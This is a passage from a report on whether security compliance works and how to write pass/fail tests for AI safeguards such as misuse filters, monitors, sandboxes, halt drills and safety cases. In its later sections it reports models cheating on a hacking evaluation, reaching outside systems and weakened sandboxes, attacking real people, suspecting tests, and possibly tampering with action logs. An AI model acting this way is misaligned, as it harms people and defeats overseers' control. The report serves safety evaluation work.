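The researchers then asked four outside experts about 49 of the problems, giving priority to the most serious. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, called ten plausible and rejected three. The panel was small, and only one member assessed PCI DSS. The experts also pointed out that many organisations take extra precautions that would prevent some of the problems. But all four had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, which gives companies a reason to follow them literally.

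PCI DSS required companies to fix weaknesses found in penetration tests, but it set no deadline and did not specify who was responsible. A payment-card assessor told the researchers that companies often put off this work, then assign one or two people to it full-time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection. A company could therefore learn about a weakness in January, leave it open until October and pass its audit in November.

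Other rules could make security worse. PCI DSS had extra checks that applied only if a company used certain kinds of wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a company that didn't install them had fewer checks to fail. The tax agency required people to change their passwords regularly, although research had shown that this encourages people to write them down.

Compliance also takes up staff time. One organisation in the study assigned 10% of its workforce solely to compliance. New York City's cyber command spent about four months preparing for a tax-data audit of a network with roughly 150 users. As with the State Department's 95,000 pages of security documents, staff might have done more good by spending some of that time fixing computers.

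Standards can improve when someone reports a problem. Version 3.2 of PCI DSS let a company limit its protections to the part of its network that held card data, so an intruder could start from a poorly protected computer elsewhere on the network. The researchers learned that version 4 would extend the protections to the whole network. But when they contacted the tax agency nine times over three months, they received only automated replies.

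### Target and the accusations against Delve

Auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013. Attackers broke in that November using a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They moved through Target's internal network to its tills and stole the details of 40 million payment cards.

Target may have met the standard in September and let its security slip afterwards, which would call for more frequent checks. The auditors may have missed something, which would call for better auditors. Or the standard may not have required the protection Target needed, in which case the standard should be improved. The breach shows that a certificate is not sufficient protection, but a single case can't show whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches than others.

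A certificate may also mean little because nobody did the work behind it. In March 2026, an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits, of faking this work on a large scale. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company fabricated evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks. The group claimed that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights.

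Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that what its critics call pre-filled evidence was standard templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator has since dropped the company. Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud by itself, because SOC 2 reports share a lot of standard text, but identical test results for companies with different systems would be much harder to explain.

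Auditors had complained about cheap reports before the Delve story broke. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, a director at Schellman describes reports that are "exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman benefits from this criticism because it sells more thorough audits, but customers can check the claim by comparing a few reports.

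The law firm WSGR reports that in December 2025, US prosecutors also announced the indictment of a former senior manager at a government contractor on charges of falsely claiming that her employer had put required security controls in place. Both the indictment and the claims about Delve are only accusations. The six certificates that Rahaman and colleagues obtained are better evidence that systems can be certified despite security flaws, because the researchers had planted the flaws and knew which ones remained.

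### Which controls go with fewer losses

Researchers need to compare many organisations to find out whether controls reduce harm. Woods and Seymour (2024) reviewed 18 such studies in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, 11 from industry and seven by academics. Each study had to cover real systems facing real attackers and measure outcomes that mattered to the whole organisation, such as insurance claims.

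Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables from these studies, along with how strongly each was related to the outcome. The studies used different methods, so the researchers looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top instead of averaging the results. The most effective was reducing the attack surface, the parts of a company's systems that an attacker can reach, for example by closing unused network connections. The second was installing security updates quickly.

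These are some of the results in the review, several of them from the insurance broker Marsh and the cyber insurer Coalition:

| Control or weakness | Source of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening, such as turning off unneeded features | Marsh | 5.58 times less likely to make a claim |
| Software that its maker no longer supports | Coalition | 3.69 times the odds of a claim |
| One unresolved critical vulnerability | Coalition | 33% more likely to make a claim |
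| Multi-factor authentication on an account | Microsoft | 99% lower risk of someone taking over the account |
| Multi-factor authentication across a company | Marsh | The smallest reduction in claims among 11 controls |

The last two rows seem to conflict. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone app, protects individual accounts very well. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may lose some of the benefit by introducing it unevenly, or that Marsh's clients may face more skilled attackers.

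Uneven use of multi-factor authentication would also explain why a checklist can miss the problem. If one company protects all 1,000 of its accounts with it and another protects 990, both can answer yes when an insurer asks whether they use it, but an attacker can still try the second company's ten unprotected accounts.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and that laws requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The first conclusion fits the evidence well and counts against any framework that only lists controls. The second is broader than it needs to be, because a law can also specify how a control is implemented. A law requiring companies to "use multi-factor authentication" might achieve little, but one requiring it on every account, with a monthly check for exceptions, would deal with the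 ten accounts directly.

All these comparisons may partly reflect differences between the companies. In one of the studies, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help a company recover files that criminals have already locked, so the companies that used it were probably better run in general and more likely to have good backups.

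The bias can also make a useful control look harmful. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, warn that simple correlations between security and harm can be spurious. A bank has more security controls than a bakery but also attracts more attackers, so a careless comparison might suggest that controls cause attacks. Differences in company size can also distort comparisons. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

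Woods and Seymour both list the insurer Coalition as an employer or affiliation, and they use its data. Coalition has a commercial interest in this subject, but it also loses money if it misjudges which customers will make claims.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

These studies compared controls, but the UK also has figures for a certificate, Cyber Essentials. The government launched it in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks, and requires it for some public contracts. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection. An organisation earns the basic certificate through a self-assessment that a certifier reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, a tester also checks the organisation's systems.

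A 2019 study by Such and colleagues, which Woods and Seymour describe, gave an early estimate of how well the Cyber Essentials scheme works. The researchers invented four companies and randomly chose 200 real software vulnerabilities, of which 137 could have affected at least one of them. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137. However, the researchers assumed that the companies installed updates on time, which many real companies don't. They also chose vulnerabilities at random, while attackers choose the ones that work best for them and never exploit about 95% of those known.

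Insurance claims are better evidence because they come from real losses. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) repeats an official figure from 2023 that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. In an October 2024 speech, published as the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister put the figure at 92% and said of the scheme that "we can now prove that it does" improve security.

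A difference in claims doesn't prove that certification reduces breaches, because organisations choose whether to get certified. Only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Those organisations, fewer than 1% of the total, may already have been more careful than the rest.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones have a 10% chance, whether or not they are certified. If every certified organisation is careful but only one in ten of the others is, 1% of certified organisations will make a claim, compared with 9.1% of the rest. The certified group's claim rate will be 89% lower because it contains no careless organisations.

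The real gap between careful and careless organisations may be smaller than it appears. Comparing organisations with the same insurance policy removes some differences between them but could add another. Many certifiers include free insurance with the certificate, as CyberSmart notes, and an organisation that forgets about its free policy won't claim on it.

An insurer setting a price or a company choosing a supplier wants to know whether certified organisations are safer, and they probably are. Whether certification is the cause makes little difference to them. A government that wants to make certification compulsory does need to know whether it is the cause, because careless organisations may not become more careful when they are forced to get certified.

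Evidence from firms that were required to get certified would therefore be more convincing. The wealth manager St James's Place requires its partner firms to hold Cyber Essentials Plus. In IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, the company reports about 80% fewer security incidents. Self-selection is a less likely explanation here, but without a similar group of firms that did not have to get certified, other changes could account for some of the drop. IASME also helps run the scheme and has an interest in its success.

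The UK government published Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) on the day of the minister's speech. The government's summary of the findings, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, says the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including larger ones that also use other standards. The evaluation also cites the 80% figure, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

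A lottery could show more clearly whether certification prevents incidents. IASME describes a programme that paid for 311 small organisations to get Cyber Essentials Plus. If a future programme of that size had twice as many suitable applicants as places, the government could choose the winners at random and compare the two groups a year later. With a normal claim rate of 5%, the government could expect about 16 incidents among the 311 organisations that missed out, but only one or two among the winners if the certificate prevented 92% of incidents.

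### Why requirements pile up

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that some claims about security controls can't be tested at all. He starts by noting that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. A system that has survived for ten years may not have faced an attacker capable of breaking into it.

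One break-in at a company with a firewall refutes the claim that a firewall is sufficient for security. Nobody can refute the claim that changing passwords every 90 days is necessary for security, because that would require showing that a system is secure even though its users never change their passwords, and nobody can show that. If a company kept the same passwords for ten years without trouble, a defender of the rule could still reply that it had been lucky.

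As a result, Herley argues, controls can only "ratchet upward" in response to new information. A break-in at a compliant company is a reason to add a control, but even years without a break-in don't prove that a control is unnecessary. This would help explain how PCI DSS reached 851 controls, although having more kinds of technology to protect would have the same effect.

One reply is that security is a matter of degree. A reader commenting on Schneier's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a blog post about Herley's paper, points out that you may be able to compare how secure two things are even if you can't call either one secure. Researchers could compare break-ins at 5,000 companies that require password changes with those at 5,000 similar companies that don't. Equal rates wouldn't disprove that the rule is necessary for perfect security, but few companies would want to keep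 it.

Comparing break-ins across companies seems to be a reasonable way to test controls against common attacks, and organisations do sometimes drop controls. In 2017, NIST advised them to require password changes only when there was evidence of theft, rather than on a regular schedule. But the comparison needs many break-ins and similar companies, and neither is available for the worst risks from AI.

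*Guarantees in Security* (2024) responds differently, arguing that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. A developer that claimed its filter stopped every known jailbreak could narrow the claim or repair the filter each time someone found an exception. This is a good way to improve claims that a control is sufficient, which Herley agrees can be refuted, but it doesn't show how to remove an unnecessary control.

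### What checklists do well

Checklists work best for faults that are simple, well known and easy to observe. All six scanners in the payment-card experiment found the shop's default database password and its openly browsable folders, and the shop had to fix both to get each certificate. When Rahaman and colleagues scanned the 1,203 real websites, they found neither fault on any of them. This is what one would expect if the scans worked, although better default settings in the software may partly explain it.

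A checklist also gives organisations a place to start. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Above and Beyond*, describe compliance programmes as a minimum baseline, to which organisations add their own measures where they see gaps. New York City's cyber command, for example, has a board that reviews every request to change its systems and an automatic alert for any new device on its networks, neither of which the tax agency required.

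Companies may benefit from compliance even when it doesn't prevent a breach. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that protects businesses from liability for data breaches if they have adopted suitable controls, such as those in NIST's cybersecurity framework. The law encourages small businesses to adopt controls they might otherwise ignore, but it could also encourage them to stop once they have enough for a legal defence.

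The controls with the best evidence behind them are among the easiest to put on a checklist. A scanner can count open network connections from outside, and an assessor can compare the date of an update with the date a company installed it. Marsh found that organisations that fixed severe vulnerabilities within seven days were less likely to make a claim. A standard could set a seven-day deadline, and there would be at least some evidence that companies that meet it lose less money.

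## How to write a pass/fail test for an AI control

A filter that stops people misusing an AI model is harder to test than a deadline for security updates, because the company first has to decide what counts as misuse, who will try to get past the filter, and how many successful attempts it will accept.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sets out five steps in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence about how well they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is sufficient. In the first step, for example, the developer turns a rule against using the model for cyberattacks into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use.

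That is a performance requirement, but UK AISI gives no figure for it. Read literally, it would be broken by a single success against the filter, and no filter is that good. A developer could also follow the steps in order and still gather all its evidence before deciding how much would be enough.

### A specification for a misuse filter

Suppose a developer sells a coding model in two versions. The public version has a filter against requests for help with breaking into computers. Vetted security firms can buy the same model without the filter. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable's stronger safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone.

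Before each release, the developer runs this test (the numbers are invented, apart from the sample size, which follows from the threshold):

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Harm covered | A user of the public version gets working code for breaking into a system that the user has no right to enter |
| Testers | Professional security testers who did not build the filter. They know what it should block but not how it works, and they have 30 minutes for each trial |
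| Trial | One tester pursues one task in one conversation. Every task is different, and the unfiltered version has already completed it |
| Measure | The share of trials that end in a miss. A trial is a miss if either of two reviewers judges that the code would work |
| Threshold | A miss rate below 1%, shown with 95% confidence |
| Sample | 299 tasks, drawn at random from a longer secret list |
| Decision rule | No misses is a pass. One miss is a failure, and the company must repair the filter and pass with 299 new tasks before release |
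| Wrongful blocks | The filter also fails if it blocks more than 20 of 1,000 ordinary programming requests |
| Void events | The company changes the model or filter during the test, sees the tasks in advance, tests the wrong version, or loses the record of any trial. A miss that happened before the void event still counts |

The unfiltered model has to complete each task first. Otherwise, the developer could fill the list with tasks the model can't do, and the filter would get credit for blocking help the model could not have given.

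The test limits wrongful blocks because a filter that blocked everything would pass a test that counted only misses. Developers do adjust the balance between misses and wrongful blocks. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. The filter could have become more accurate or more lenient. A count of blocks can't show which, so a company needs to measure misses as well.

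A test result also needs a record of how much effort testers put into finding failures. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable, which would be reassuring after 1,000 hours of expert work but almost meaningless after ten.

The rule that earlier misses still count stops a company from dismissing a bad result by finding a fault in the test. UK AISI describes a hacking evaluation that staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The test could not measure hacking ability, but it produced important evidence about the model's behavior.

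Tests of AI agents also need a rule for stopping, because the test itself can do harm. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after agents took action against real people during one of them. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI set three conditions for restarting: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs the evaluations.

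### Why 299 trials

If a filter misses a share *p* of tasks and the trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a filter that misses exactly 1% of tasks, that chance is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%, with 299 trials and slightly above 5% with 298. A test that allows no misses therefore needs at least 299 trials to ensure that a filter that misses 1% or more of tasks passes no more than 5% of the time.

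This is what "95% confidence" means here. It does not mean that a filter that passes has a 95% chance of being good. That chance also depends on how many bad filters companies submit. If no trial has a miss, 3 divided by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the miss rate. After 300 trials without a miss, the rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%.

The test is hard on good filters. One that misses 0.5% of tasks, half the limit, would pass only about 22% of the time (0.995²⁹⁹). To have a 95% chance of passing, a filter would have to miss no more than about 1 task in 5,800. The developer can make the test fairer by running more trials and allowing a few misses:

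| True miss rate | Chance of passing: 299 trials, no misses | Chance of passing: 1,049 trials, up to 5 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 0.25% | 47% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 57% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

A filter with a miss rate right at the 1% limit is equally likely to pass either test. The larger test takes about 525 hours of testers' time instead of 150, and the company has to defend a pass that includes five known misses. The company also has to choose between the tests before it starts. If it began with 299 trials, saw two misses and then extended the test to 1,049, it would be giving itself a second chance to pass.

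Repeating the test causes the same problem. A filter that misses 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about an even chance of passing at least once if the company runs the test 14 times without repairing anything. The specification therefore requires a repair after each failure. A customer should also ask how many times the company took the test.

The first example test in this report, which required a misuse monitor to catch at least 380 of 400 planted examples, makes no allowance for chance. A monitor that really catches only 94% of misuse would pass it almost a quarter of the time. That may be acceptable for a monthly check, since a weak monitor is unlikely to pass by chance every month, but it would be a poor basis for a single decision to release a model.

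### A 1% miss rate against a persistent attacker

Attackers can try more than once. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% would require a filter that misses no more than about 1 attempt in 2,000. The company would need more than 5,800 trials without a miss to show that its filter meets this standard.

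It is usually easier to limit the number of attempts. If the company closes an account after five blocked requests, an attacker with one account has about a 5% chance of success before losing it. UK AISI calls such measures access safeguards and treats them separately from system safeguards, such as the filter. The developer in the example should therefore test its access safeguards as well as the filter, for instance by checking how quickly it closes an account and whether a banned user can return.

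Whether a 1% threshold is low enough therefore depends on how many attempts a service allows. It may be low enough for a service that stops people after five attempts and far too high for one that lets them keep trying all night.

### When 300 prompts count as 55

Writing 299 different tasks is slow, so testers may instead write 30 templates and produce ten variants of each. That gives 300 tasks, but the variants of a template resemble each other, so a filter that detects one will probably detect the rest.

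Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, which is 0 when the results of variants are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. With *m* variants of each template and a correlation of *r*, the effective sample size is the total number of prompts divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 prompts count as 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55, and a test without a miss would show only that the miss rate is below about 5%. If *r* is 1, the prompts count as 30 and the bound is 9.5%.

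A perfect score makes this harder to notice, because a company can't estimate the correlation from identical results. It has to either assume a value beforehand or write tasks that really are different.

The source of the examples can matter even more than their number. Monitors are AI models that review what an agent does and flag anything harmful. Developers have few real examples of such harm before a release, so they fabricate some to test them. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the attacks were generated.

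On those figures, a developer could pass a 1% limit or miss it by a factor of 23 without changing the monitor. A larger sample would not help, since 100,000 examples of the wrong kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. A specification can reduce the problem by requiring testers to generate tasks in several independent ways and judge the filter on its worst result. This would still miss any kind of attack that none of the testers thought of. According to UK AISI, how to show that fabricated attacks are representative of real ones is an unsolved problem.

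The arithmetic for compliance audits is the same. If an auditor checks 25 departing employees and finds that the company removed everyone's access on time, the auditor can be 90% confident that the rate of late removals is below about 9%. A company with 1,000 departing employees could still have been late for almost 90 of them. The auditor would need to check 230 employees and find no late removals to bring that limit below 1%. For a control like this, though, the company could use software to compare the dates for all 1,000 instead of sampling.

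A sample, or even a full search, covers only the list it starts from. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking evaluations. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. An auditor should likewise check that a list of leavers is complete before choosing 25 names from it.

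### Attackers who adapt

The formula for 299 trials assumes that each trial is independent, which is a poor description of a determined attacker. An attacker who has failed 60 times may find a method on the next attempt that works on every later task. The miss rate measured the week before would then be little help in predicting later misses.

The effort needed to get around a control is a better measure here. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, said that testers could still get around the safeguards of every system the institute had tested. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

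A rule that no such method may exist would have failed every one of those systems and told customers nothing about which was better. A rule that sets a minimum number of hours could have separated them. The developer could therefore add a second part to its specification:

> Four professional testers share 200 hours. They see the result of every attempt and may change their approach. If they find a single method that works on at least 10 of 20 new tasks, the filter fails.

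This part of the test has no confidence level because it is one result from one team. Another team might find a jailbreak in 20 hours that the first could not find in 200. The company can hire a second team, or pay outsiders for any jailbreak they report, but it can't calculate how many hours the best attacker would need. The two parts work best together, because the 299 trials give a rate for ordinary misuse and the 200 hours give a rough idea of how well the filter resists skilled people who keep trying.

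### Models that suspect a test

A filter that only classifies text should work the same way in a test as in real use, but the model behind it might not. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which looks for behaviour that the developer did not intend, such as sabotage.

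Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 300 trials but suspects a test in 96% of them. In the worst case, suspicion always makes it behave well, so only the other 12 trials are informative. Twelve trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 22%.

That is probably too pessimistic, since a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers, using tools that read the model's internal states, connected Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a choice it made. If the same share of the 300 trials had to be discarded, 171 would remain and the bound would be about 1.7%. The gap between 1.7% and 22% is large, and cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even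 in which direction.

It is not obvious whether a model will behave better or worse when it suspects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the incident that led UK AISI to pause its hacking evaluations. It found that the earlier model Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Suspecting a test may have made its behaviour worse. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

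Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. A decision rule can follow this advice by counting a failure whatever the model suspected, but giving less weight to a pass if the model suspected a test. It is hard to quantify how much less, so a company should at least publish how often the model suspected a test next to the score.

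### When a result expires

A pass, like a FIPS 140 validation, applies only to the version tested. If the developer retrains the filter so that it blocks half as many requests, the results of the old 299 trials no longer apply. The pass also stops applying if the filter stays the same but the model behind it becomes much better at breaking into computers, because each miss could then do more damage.

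UK AISI recommends reassessing safeguards regularly because people develop new jailbreaks. Monitors also depend on how legible the agent's behaviour is. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A monitor that passed its test with one agent may therefore do worse with a newer one.

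The developer could add a rule that a pass expires after six months, after any change to the filter, or when a new model scores more than an agreed amount higher on a hacking benchmark. Small changes make this rule hard to follow, because a company that updates its filter every week can't run 299 half-hour trials each time. It might run a smaller automated test weekly and keep the full one for larger changes.

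### Whether anyone set the pass line first

Public bodies have written good advice on how to measure AI systems but much less on what result is good enough. The most recent example is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. It asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start. It recommends choosing the number of test items with a power analysis, which calculates the sample size needed to detect an effect of a given size. Evaluators should also report the uncertainty in their results and record the exact version of the model. If they adjust their method as they go, they should do so on different items from those used for the final score.

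The network describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their approach and objectives before they collect data, as best practice. Preregistration is close to setting a pass mark in advance, but an evaluator can preregister a method without deciding which score would be a failure. The document mainly covers automated tests of what models can do, and does not cover safeguard testing or the interpretation of results.

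techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that UK AISI did not intend its evaluations to certify systems as safe or unsafe. That is sensible for a research body that doesn't decide which models a company may release, but it leaves developers to set the pass mark.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. The evaluation has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

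When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model had used files or credentials from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. According to Pogorelec, the figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. If each model faced 1,700 scenarios, 3.1% and 3.3% are about 53 and 56 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fall from 39% is far too large to be due to chance, so the newer models clearly do better on this test.

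Whether 3.1% is good enough is a separate question. O'Rahilly and Kaviani explain that Anthropic runs Siren before deployment to identify concerning behaviour and "decide what to address", so it is a way to look for problems, not a condition that a model must meet. Someone who set the limit after seeing the result could make the model pass by picking 5% or fail by picking 1%.

The definition of failure matters just as much. 杨 distinguishes trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is outside it, and using it without reasonable justification. Recent models tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of unjustified use was only 0.6% to 1.6%. With a 5% limit, the same model would fail under the first definition and pass under the third.

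Anthropic also tested several protections, such as telling the model what its sandbox allows and checking its actions before they run. With all of them in place, 杨 reports, the rate of unjustified use fell to 0% for five models. If each zero came from 1,700 independent scenarios, the true rate would probably be below 0.2%. But the scenarios share 26 sandboxes, with about 65 scenarios in each. If the correlation between scenarios in the same sandbox were 0.1, the 1,700 would count as only about 230 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 1.3%. Anthropic warns against reading the results as the probability of such behaviour in real use.

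Siren is still a reasonable test, with a defined scenario, a large sample and published results. Before the next model is ready, a company could turn it into a pass/fail test by adding one sentence that defines a passing result.

### A halt drill

Some controls are things that people do. A company may have a procedure for stopping an AI agent that starts to misbehave, and the written procedure can be excellent while the phone number in it is two years out of date. A drill can test this:

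> Twice a quarter, at a random hour and without warning, a member of another team starts a harmless job that imitates a listed emergency. The control fails if staff don't detect and stop the job within 30 minutes of its first suspicious action, or if they stop the wrong job. After a failure, the company has 14 days to fix the cause and must then pass two more drills.

The clock starts at the suspicious action, whereas OpenAI's 35-second claim counts from the decision to intervene. OpenAI's response in September, when it took more than two hours to stop a job, would have failed this drill.

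In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for the evaluator METR, Rein (2026) argues that companies should protect the systems that record an agent's actions as carefully as any other critical security system, because an agent might tamper with them. For the same reason, the drill's times should come from a clock and a log that the job can't alter. One drill could also test whether staff notice when the usual monitoring screen is switched off.

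A drill is useful for finding procedures that are plainly broken, which a single drill can do, but it can't establish a low failure rate. Eight drills in a year without a failure show only that the procedure fails less than about 31% of the time, with 95% confidence. At that pace, it would take 37 years to complete the 299 failure-free drills needed to show a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence.

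The company can learn more by recording how long each stop took as well as whether it passed. Eight stops that took 4 to 7 minutes are much more reassuring than eight that took 27 to 29, although all of them meet the limit.

### A safety case for what resists counting

Suppose a developer's control is "Before staff use a new model, reviewers check it for harmful hidden aims." If reviewers miss a hidden aim, nobody may ever find out. The developer also releases perhaps five models a year, so a tester has no list of 299 tasks to draw from.

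A structured argument of the kind known as a safety case may serve better here. Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones and give the evidence for each. To make the argument capable of failing, the developer can also write down what would defeat each claim (the example is invented):

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can find hidden aims | They found 4 of 5 that colleagues had secretly trained into test models | They miss 2 of the next 5 |
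| The model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | Its behaviour in real work matches its behaviour in the review | Staff find a serious act in real work that the review did not predict |
| If reviewers miss an aim, other controls limit the harm | The company has passed its last eight halt drills | It fails a drill, or the model gets access that the case did not assume |

The individual pieces of evidence are weak. Reviewers who found 4 of 5 planted aims could still miss almost two-thirds of such aims on average. The argument also depends on the claims supporting each other, and careful people may disagree about whether they do. But in the last column, the developer commits to withdrawing the argument if certain things happen, and "reviewers check the model" includes no such commitment.

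Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has much of this structure. It bases its argument on eight numbered claims, including that severe misalignment of an unknown kind across all situations is very unlikely. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It states its conclusions mostly in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

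Evidence can change these ratings. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in hacking evaluations had made the company less certain. To turn such ratings into a pass/fail criterion, a developer would have to say in advance which rating stops a release and what evidence would lead to that rating.

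Safety cases can also include calculations, which can help determine where to set the filter's threshold, a question its specification left open. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer whose testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. The developer then puts the estimate into a model of uplift, the extra help the AI gives to people who want to do harm.

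In a simple example with invented numbers, a company believes that getting past its filter takes 50 hours and that four people a year would persist that long. The model's help would raise each person's chance of carrying out a serious attack from 1% to 3%. That gives an expected 4 × 0.02, or 0.08, extra attacks a year, about one every 12 years. If someone found a method that took five hours, and 60 people a year were willing to spend that long, the figure would be 1.2 a year.

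The company can measure the hours, but it can do little more than guess how many people would persist, and the answer is proportional to that number. The calculation still gives the company a reason for the limit it sets. If it will accept no more than one extra attack in ten years, it can accept at most five people who persist. It can then work out how many hours of effort would deter the rest, and write that number into the filter's test before testing begins.

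## Who runs the test and who can check the result

A developer can write a good test for its filter, run the test itself and publish the score. A customer who reads that the filter blocked all 299 tasks must then trust that the developer counted every miss and did not restart the test after a failure. An outside tester can replace some of that trust with evidence, but needs access, competence, independence and a criterion.

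For the filter test, the tester needs access to the records of any earlier attempts and to the unfiltered model, which is needed to confirm that the tasks are possible. A competent tester can tell whether a piece of code would really break into a system. An independent tester can report a miss without being harmed by it, for example by losing next year's contract. The criterion is the 1% limit on misses, fixed before the first trial.

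A verdict can be worth little if the tester lacks expertise, access or a clear criterion. A security expert with full access but no criterion can list 12 weaknesses, but the developer must then decide whether 12 is too many. An accountant with a clear criterion but no knowledge of hacking can confirm only that a test report exists and records a pass.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Even a well-equipped tester has to take some of what the company says on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much the tester took on trust.

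| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
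| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

OpenAI's claim that Control Room stops a model's output within 35 seconds illustrates the difference. An auditor at the bottom of the scale might read OpenAI's own log of past stops. With more access, the auditor could order the stops and time them independently. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to confirm that OpenAI wasn't running models on computers that Control Room doesn't cover, which is much harder.

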